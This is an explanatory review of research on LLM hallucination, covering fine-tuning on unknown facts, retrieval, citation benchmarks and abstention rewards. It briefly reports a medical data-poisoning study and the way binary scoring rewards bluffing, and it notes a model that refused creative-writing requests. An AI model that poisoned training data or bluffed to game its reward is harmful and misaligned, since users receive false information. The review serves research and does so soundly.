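A true fine-tuning example can still do harm if it states a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they drew one answer at temperature zero and 16 at temperature 0.5. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if all ten answers at temperature zero were right. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown, 24% were highly known, and the model got the rest right only some of the time.

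They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in any of the sets. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. They continued others for 50 passes, until the model had learned every example.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
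|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right at temperature zero | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning made the model worse at questions it could already answer. Before fine-tuning, it had answered the highly known questions correctly every time at temperature zero, but after 50 passes over unrelated new facts it got almost half of them wrong. Early stopping avoids most of this damage because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones and has learned few of them when training stops. Removing the unknown facts gives the same protection without the need to stop at the right moment. The most useful facts to keep were those the model sometimes got right, rather than the best-known ones, because training on them made it better at other facts of that kind.

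Across all the mixtures, accuracy followed a nearly straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the fine-tuning set. Learning an unknown example therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. The equation describes a correlation fitted across many stages of training, but the comparison between fine-tuning sets is a controlled experiment. The experiment's main weakness is that it used a single model.

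Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues have since repeated it on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). When they trained the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when they trained it on known facts alone.

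They also tested two remedies. In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model for one pass on known facts and saves a frozen copy. The developer then trains the model on all the facts, penalizing it when its next-token probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the accuracy loss from 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The other remedy, for developers who do not need the new facts, is to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned the question format and about 1% of the new facts, and kept its accuracy on the old ones at 93%. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers. Factual accuracy there fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

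### Overwritten facts and the habit of guessing

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge, because the damage spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning set. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test this, they taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the habit were the cause, both kinds should do equal damage, since both give the model the same practice in stating unknown facts. But training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million with codes lowered it by at most 4.

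Their simplified mathematical model of memory accounts for this. When the model learns a new fact, the score of each possible answer to an old question changes by

change = (push towards the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects)

The overlap measures how similar the model's internal representations of the subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore shifts the model towards placing Milan in Greece too. A random code disturbs what the model learned about Milan less because it overlaps less with Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues made 10,000 names look more like real ones in four steps, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

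Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know also does more harm to tasks with similar wording. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented people. Unknown facts in one task lowered accuracy on that task by 26%, on similarly worded tasks by 17% to 19%, and on differently worded tasks by only about 6%, even if the meaning was the same. Unknown facts also did more harm when the fine-tuning set contained no known facts of the same type. For example, a few unknown birth years were worse alone than among many known ones. Putting known facts last, as a fifth of the training examples, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well.

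Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so their results don't rule out that it also picks up a habit of guessing about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked at long answers, where such guesses would appear. They split the target answers in a set of 3,468 conversations into claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and asked the pretrained model each question twice. They kept a claim if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. About 79% of factual claims passed, and another model rewrote the target answers to remove the rest.

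They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but it declined 252 of the requests, up from 4 before fine-tuning. By these figures, unsupported claims fell by almost 80%, from about 9,000 to 2,000, and supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The method mostly made the model more cautious. Some of the caution was misplaced, since in another test the model refused 30 of 541 instructions, most of them for creative writing.

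In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues isolated the cause by changing only which factual claims they kept in the fine-tuning data. The prompts and the number of refusals stayed the same.

| Known claims in the fine-tuning answers | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the data was constant, so the model must have learned from the claims themselves whether to answer when it lacked knowledge. Interference and a habit of guessing therefore both seem to be real. In the middle row, removing only some of the unknown claims brought almost no benefit, which is discouraging for developers. However, the result comes from one small model, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

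Questioning a model about every claim takes a lot of compute, and a fact's popularity may be an easier way to estimate whether the model knows it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on widely known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones.

### How often a fact must appear

Removing unknown facts from the fine-tuning data does not teach the model those facts. To teach it a rare fact, developers usually have to include the fact many times in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over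 55% when there were around 10,000. This correlation may arise simply because questions about popular subjects are easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents. Its accuracy fell on the questions that depended on them.

Stating each fact in several wordings also helps. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. A model trained on only one wording of each biography could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the person. With several wordings, it could answer most of them. Dang and colleagues used the same technique to create their "known" facts, adding a round of pretraining on 50 rewordings of each biography. Training on several rewordings may also be a safer way to update stale facts than fine-tuning on a single example. Becker and colleagues likewise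 consider further pretraining or retrieval better than fine-tuning for adding knowledge.

Rewording conflicts with deduplication, since a strict filter for near copies might delete the new versions. It also does not remove the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues estimate from facts that appear only once. Rewording those facts lowers the number that appear only once, but it does not add any facts the text was missing.

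### Planted falsehoods and the missing evidence on large models

A small proportion of false text can also have a measurable effect. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens.

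Laboratories do not publish the comparisons needed to tell whether cleaning matters as much for the largest models. To measure the effect of a pretraining filter, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without it. The controlled fine-tuning experiments used much smaller models, and the largest of known size has 32 billion parameters. Becker and colleagues could not trace how the official version of Qwen 3 4B improved during post-training, because its data mixture and intermediate versions are not available. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 team aligned its fine-tuning examples with what the models had learned in pretraining, but this does not show how many hallucinations the alignment prevented.

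If a filter deleted every page that gives the wrong value for coal coke, 28.0, but no remaining page gave the correct value, 24.8, the model would still have to guess or abstain.

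## Giving the model documents to answer from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. A model that never learned the heating value of coal coke can still answer correctly if the search finds a reference table that lists it. The developer can update the table without retraining the model, and the user can check the answer against it. But the search may miss the table, and the model may misread or ignore it.

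### From the question to the cited answer

A RAG system starts by turning the user's message into a search query. If someone asks for the higher heating value of coke, the query should include "coal", since many pages about Coke are about the soft drink. It should also keep "higher", because fuels have a lower heating value too, and a page with only that figure would lead the model to an answer that is faithful to the page but wrong. The model needs to rewrite a follow-up such as "And per tonne?" as a full question before searching. For complicated questions, a method called Self-Ask has the model split the question into simpler ones and search for each.

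The system then searches the web or a private collection. Keyword search looks for the words of the query, while vector search looks for passages with a similar meaning. To prepare for vector search, the developer cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the query in the same way and compares the lists:

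similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here *q* and *d* are the lists for the query and the passage, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are their lengths as vectors. A result near 1 means the query and the passage are about the same thing. But a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer, and a description of coke ovens may score higher than a bare table of figures. Some passage will also always be the closest, even if no document in the collection has the answer, so the model may get no warning that the evidence is missing.

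Next, the system ranks the candidates and keeps a few. A wrong or outdated page can rank highly because it matches the query well, and the model may not detect the problem. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wan and colleagues in which models gave more weight to how relevant a text looked than to signs of credibility, such as scientific references. But references can also mislead models. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that, on average, seven models hallucinated more when a claim came with a citation, whether real or fabricated. The effect varied, and some fabricated citations made certain models hallucinate less.

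The system puts the chosen passages into the prompt with the question. Including more passages raises the chance that one contains the answer, but also adds distractions. Pham and colleagues tested this by placing one helpful document among 12, 20 or 30 others that looked relevant but didn't help. When the helpful document came first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with 12 distractors, 6.3% with 20 and 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell much less, from 32.7% to 29.5%. The position of the helpful document made little difference in this test, although earlier models tended to overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt.

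When the model then writes its answer, it may take a number from the wrong row of the table, or give the 28.0 it learned in pretraining instead of the table's 24.8. It may also fail to extract a fact from a document in a language that was rare in its training, as *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* points out. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model has to abstain or answer from memory.

Many systems have the model cite a source for each claim. The model usually generates citations the same way as the rest of the text, so the source may not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early evaluation of the search-based chatbot Perplexity in which its citations had "little correlation with factual precision". Some systems therefore check the finished answer against its sources in a separate step.

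### Which repair helps most

Suppose that retrieval finds the evidence for 80% of questions. The model misreads that evidence 5% of the time. When the evidence is missing, it answers wrongly half the time, and otherwise abstains or happens to know the answer. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is then:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 14%

Evidence is missing for only a fifth of the questions, but those questions produce more than two thirds of the errors.

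| Fault | Wrong answers if the developer halves the fault | Wrong answers if the developer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval misses the evidence (20% of questions) | 9.5% | 5% |
| The model misreads the evidence (5% of the time) | 12% | 10% |
| The model answers wrongly without evidence (50% of the time) | 9% | 4% |

Teaching the model to abstain when it lacks evidence reduces errors the most, though only slightly more than better retrieval does. With perfect retrieval, however, the system would answer 95% of questions correctly, compared with only 76% if it abstained whenever the evidence was missing. It is therefore better to work on abstention where errors have serious consequences, and on retrieval where users need answers.

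These results depend on the model reading the evidence well. If it misread the evidence 30% of the time, the total error rate would be 34%, and perfect retrieval would lower it only to 30%. Models can err at least this often on hard questions. When Pham and colleagues gave models only the helpful document, o3-mini answered 56.7% of their questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 48.0%.

Retrieval can also make a system less accurate. For example, a model that gets 10% of questions wrong on its own might get 14% wrong with retrieval. This can happen when irrelevant passages cause the model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

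To find these percentages for a real system, a developer must know whether the passages contained enough evidence for each answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) gives a model the question and the passages and has it judge whether the answer can be inferred from them. Another model sorts the system's answers into correct, abstained and hallucinated. The developer can then calculate the share of hallucinated answers separately for sufficient and insufficient passages, which gives the 5% and 50% in the example.

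Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. A page on how steelmakers use coke is relevant to the question about coke's heating value but doesn't contain enough to answer it. Because the judging model isn't given the correct answer, a page that wrongly gives the value as 28.0 still counts as sufficient. Developers therefore have to check separately for false and outdated sources.

### HalluHard and the gap between a source and its contents

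*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can support detailed answers with citations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the coding questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

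Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question, then a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

For law, research and medicine, another system judges the answers one claim at a time:

1. A model extracts claims from the answer, each with its cited source.
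2. A planning model searches the web for the source and other evidence. It gets five results per search and can search up to five times.
3. The system opens a few of the results in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

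The claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. Reading the full text matters because short search-engine extracts can easily omit a figure from a table or a footnote. An older judging method, SAFE, used only those extracts. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so a model with web search checks the whole answer for invented packages, imports and functions. One such error makes the whole answer a hallucination.

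Fan and colleagues tested the judge against two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from research answers. Its decisions matched the students' joint verdict on 97.0% of sources and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. The judge is therefore nearly as consistent as a person, though the test covered only ten answers in one field.

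The results below are for the two models tested both with and without web search. The figures are shares of claims in the first three fields and shares of answers in coding.

| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
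| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from about 60% to 30%, and both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 improved greatly in research and medicine. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each coding figure comes from 600 answers and each legal figure from at most 1,500 claims. Search therefore had no clear benefit in those two cases, but the results don't show that it did harm.

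HalluHard measures grounding, so the 60% rate without search doesn't directly measure how often a user would learn something false. A true claim fails if the model gives it a reference that does not exist, and a model without search has to recall every reference from memory. A false claim can also pass if the cited source contains the same mistake.

The research questions show what search does and does not repair.

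| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources, but Opus 4.5 still hallucinated in 29.6% of its claims. The reference was sound in about three quarters of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims and almost nine tenths of GPT-5.2's. A reader who only checks that the reference exists would miss these errors. In one example from the paper, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA benchmark but described its questions as time-sensitive, although the benchmark's creators required answers that do not change over time.

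Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results. A model might therefore find a paper's title and abstract but have to guess its details. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers than Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedic sources, so the gap between them may reflect their choice of sources as well as how accurately they used them.

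In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Each prompt includes the whole conversation, so the model works from text that contains its earlier mistakes. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later turns, probably because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

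The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Fan and colleagues could not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned. They also could not test open-weight models with search because those models' services lacked built-in search.

### Legal research tools

Some commercial legal tools search a curated legal database instead of the open web. Magesh and colleagues (2025) studied such tools, and HalluHard reused their questions. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, puts the hallucination rate of legal AI tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%. HalluHard's legal rates with search, 33.0% and 35.6%, look similar but are shares of claims. Since an answer usually contains several claims, the share of answers with at least one error would probably be higher.

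A curated database excludes unreliable websites but doesn't solve the other problems. It may contain a genuine decision that a later court overturned, or two decisions on similar facts from places with different laws. A vector search can rate such cases as highly similar to the question even though only one applies. The model can also cite the right case but misstate what the court decided, the error that remained most common in HalluHard.

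### SealQA and conflicting search results

Most tests of models with search use questions that the top search result answers directly, and such questions have become easy. GPT-5 thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of that benchmark's own answers may be wrong. Pham and colleagues therefore built SealQA, a benchmark of questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. A question might involve two people with the same name, a record that has had several holders, or a false assumption. Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months. Its Seal-Hard set has 254 questions, and the 111 hardest form a smaller set, Seal-0.

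Some models got the search results through ChatGPT's built-in search, which lets the model run searches itself. The others got Google results in their prompts, added by a method called FreshPrompt.

| Model | Search method | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Built-in | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% |
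| GPT-4.1 mini | Built-in | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreshPrompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from built-in search but lost 0.4 with FreshPrompt, so being able to choose and refine queries seems to help. The GPT-5 results may be too high, because Pham and colleagues tested these models after publishing the questions and could not stop them from finding the dataset online.

In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 lost half its correct answers when it received search results. The loss was largest on facts that never change, where its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that change within a year, its accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Another comparison in the same paper shows a smaller overall fall, from 19.3% to 15.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These figures count only correct answers, and R1 abstained more often than most of the proprietary models,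 so some of the lost answers may have become abstentions instead of falsehoods.

More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. As o4-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on Seal-0 fell from 6.3% to 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can amplify misleading material, but this drop amounts to two questions out of 111. The accuracy of o3 did not decline steadily, going from 11.7% at low effort to 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

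People find the questions hard too. Five researchers who had not written any of the questions tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with Google and a limit of 15 minutes each. They got 38.8% right on average, and 50.4% when they were given five links, one of which contained the answer. The best model in that comparison, o3, scored 28.0%. SealQA is a good test of how systems handle bad search results, but its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary searches because each question was revised until several models failed it.

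Models make far fewer errors on well-documented subjects when they can search the web. OpenAI measured the share of incorrect claims in long answers, including biographies from a benchmark called FActScore. GPT-5 thinking's rate on FActScore was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. The highest rate for any model in the comparison was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it.

### Whether a model with search still needs a good memory

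If search supplies the facts, a small, cheap model might do as well as a large one that has memorised more. The SealQA results offer some support for this. GPT-5's accuracy on Seal-Hard was 20.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5 mini's without search, but only 3.6 points higher with it. Both models may have benefited from finding the dataset online, but the smaller model clearly made up for most of what it had not memorised.

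Google's FACTS suite gives similar evidence. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 on recall from memory and 73.2 on questions with search. The two tests use different questions, so the difference does not measure how much search helped, but the scores do show that a model can do badly at recall and still do well with search. Hacks/Hackers warns that Google designed the benchmark on which its own model leads, though this matters less for two scores of a competitor's model.

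The case for memory is strongest when documents disagree with what the model has learned. Suppose that the model's memory is right with probability *m* and the document with probability *d*, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the model's memory are then:

m(1 − d) : d(1 − m)

For an obscure fact, the model's memory might be right 30% of the time and the document 90%. If the two disagree, the odds are 21 to 1 in favour of the document. For a well-known fact that the model recalls correctly 98% of the time, the odds are more than 5 to 1 in favour of memory, even with an equally reliable document. Always following the document will therefore cause avoidable mistakes on familiar subjects, while always following memory will cause many more on obscure ones.

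Models seem to follow this rule only roughly. Pham and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues' finding that models rely on memory for common knowledge and on documents for rare facts, which fits the rule. But they also cite findings that models favour evidence that agrees with their memory, yet can still accept a coherent, convincing document that contradicts it. The first tendency keeps outdated knowledge in the answer, and the second lets a well-written false page override correct knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's large losses on unchanging facts fit the second pattern. Some developers change decoding so that the model favours the supplied text, but this helps only if the text is more reliable than the model's memory.

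A model also has to detect when a search is needed. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, including some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, so a system that searches only when the model abstains will skip the search for many of the facts that need it most. One possible explanation for the guessing is that obscure papers, unlike invented ones, leave just enough trace in the training data to make an answer seem possible.

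A system can search for every question, but this takes more time, and a bad page can make the model get a well-known fact wrong. A system that searches only for some questions depends on the model's calibration. The model can have large gaps in its memory as long as its confidence is low where they occur, both before the search and when the documents don't contain the answer. In the worked example, the model answered wrongly half the time when the evidence was missing. Adding documents cannot change that rate, which depends largely on whether training has rewarded the model for saying that it doesn't know.

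## Training that rewards admitting ignorance

A model that never learned the heating value of coal coke and has no document to look it up in can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know." Whether it does depends largely on how developers score its answers during post-training.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. This is true even for a birthday, where a blind guess is right one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

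They also looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Three of the other nine also use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer as correct. This would slightly increase the reward for bluffing.

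Developers compare models by their benchmark results, so they tend to keep changes that raise accuracy. Many also use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. According to *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, such rewards train a model to be a good test-taker and so encourage guessing.

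Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers, so accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly.

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
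| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −212 | −651 |

The newer model's abstentions were well chosen. If o4-mini had abstained on 51 more questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, but gpt-5-thinking-mini got only two fewer right than o4-mini. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training method. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

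### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, and deriving the penalty from it. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering with confidence *p* is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over the same denominator gives the second form, since *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*. Because 1 − *t* is positive, the expected score is positive when *p* is above *t*, negative when it is below, and zero when they are equal. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

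With *t* = 0.9, the penalty for an error is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model is 95% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain, even though it would be right four times out of five.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
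|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the second is the net score that AA-Omniscience uses.

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the threshold and the penalty. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may each be right for some unstated purpose, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. With the threshold stated, one model can be best at every setting by answering more questions when *t* is low and fewer when it is high. Kalai and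 colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions under several thresholds and comparing the number of right and wrong answers at each.

The SimpleQA scores in the first table are all negative once errors are penalised, so both models would have scored better by never answering, but neither was told of a penalty. Of the questions it attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right, so its behaviour was close to what a threshold of one half would require.

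### Labelling the questions a model cannot answer

The scoring rule doesn't by itself teach a model to abstain. The simplest way to do that is to find the questions the model gets wrong and fine-tune it to express doubt on them. An influential early version was *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024). It asks the model each question in a fine-tuning set and compares its answer with the correct one. It then ends the training example with a statement that the model is sure if the answers match, or unsure if they don't. The fine-tuned model learned to abstain on questions it couldn't answer, including in tasks it hadn't been trained on.

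The labels have to come from the particular model being trained. A question about coal coke should be marked "sure" for a model that knows the answer and "unsure" for one that doesn't, so one developer's labels may teach another developer's model to bluff when it doesn't know or refuse when it does. A single answer is also weak evidence of knowledge. A model that knows nothing will guess right on about half of true-or-false questions, and those guesses will be labeled "sure". Drawing ten answers per question helps, but the developer must then decide whether six right out of ten counts as knowing, which is also a choice of confidence threshold.

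Preference learning is another option. *TIAR* describes a 2024 method by Cheng and colleagues in which each question comes with a set of possible answers, and the model learns when to prefer "I don't know" to the others. The developer prepares these answers in advance, so they reflect the model's knowledge before training, and some preference labels become wrong as the model changes.

### Three-way rewards

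Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because the model produces new answers throughout training, and a program scores each one. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO, a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

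Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. A binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so all eight replies get −1. All eight match the average, so the model learns nothing from them. *TruthRL* instead uses a ternary reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward is now −0.75. The abstentions are 0.75 above it and the wrong answers 0.25 below, so training favours abstaining.

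If the model knows more, the same reward discourages abstention. Let *r* be the share of the group's replies that are right, *w* the share that are wrong, and *c* the penalty for an error. The average reward is r − cw, and an abstention, worth zero, beats this average when cw is greater than *r*. Rearranged, this means that training favours abstaining when

r/(r + w) < c/(1 + c)

The left side is the proportion of attempted answers that are right, a rough measure of how well the model knows the fact. If *c* is set to t/(1 − t), the right side equals *t*. The group comparison therefore applies the threshold of Kalai and colleagues without requiring the model to state its confidence. With a penalty of one, training favors abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, the abstention rate rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another.

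*TruthRL* tested the method on four benchmarks that require a lot of factual knowledge, with and without retrieved documents. *TIAR* reports that this kind of reward reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% and increased truthfulness.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much early in training and never recover. Early on, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in each of these groups the abstentions earn the highest reward. The model can then start abstaining on questions it might have learned to answer. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so no reply has an advantage and learning stops.

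Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help with these groups. In the example with six wrong answers and two abstentions, raising the penalty from one point to nine makes both the gaps between rewards and their spread nine times larger, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages as before. The penalty matters only in groups with at least one right answer, so setting it gives a developer less control over the model's caution than the formula suggests.

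*KARL* replaces the single fixed reward with one that takes account of the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can and cannot answer. *TIAR* reweights the advantages so that training adapts to each question's difficulty without anyone having to set the level of risk by hand. Both papers, from spring 2026, suggest that the three-way reward is a sound idea but needs careful handling in practice.

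### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Training can also teach a model to answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. A user or program can then decide which answers to keep. The expected reward must be highest only when the model states its actual confidence. Statisticians call such a reward a strictly proper scoring rule.

The method known as RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), uses one of the oldest such rules, the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

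y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the average penalty from the second term is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if it outputs a confidence of 30%, and −0.27 if it outputs 90%.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately, because its average reward is then p², which increases with *p*. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy, both on the subjects used in training and on others, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

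Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematical problems with the same kind of reward. They measured how much each model improved its ratio of correct answers to hallucinations, on a logarithmic scale. On BeyondAIME, a difficult mathematics test, their model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. The larger gain doesn't mean that the small model solved more problems or had a better ratio overall.

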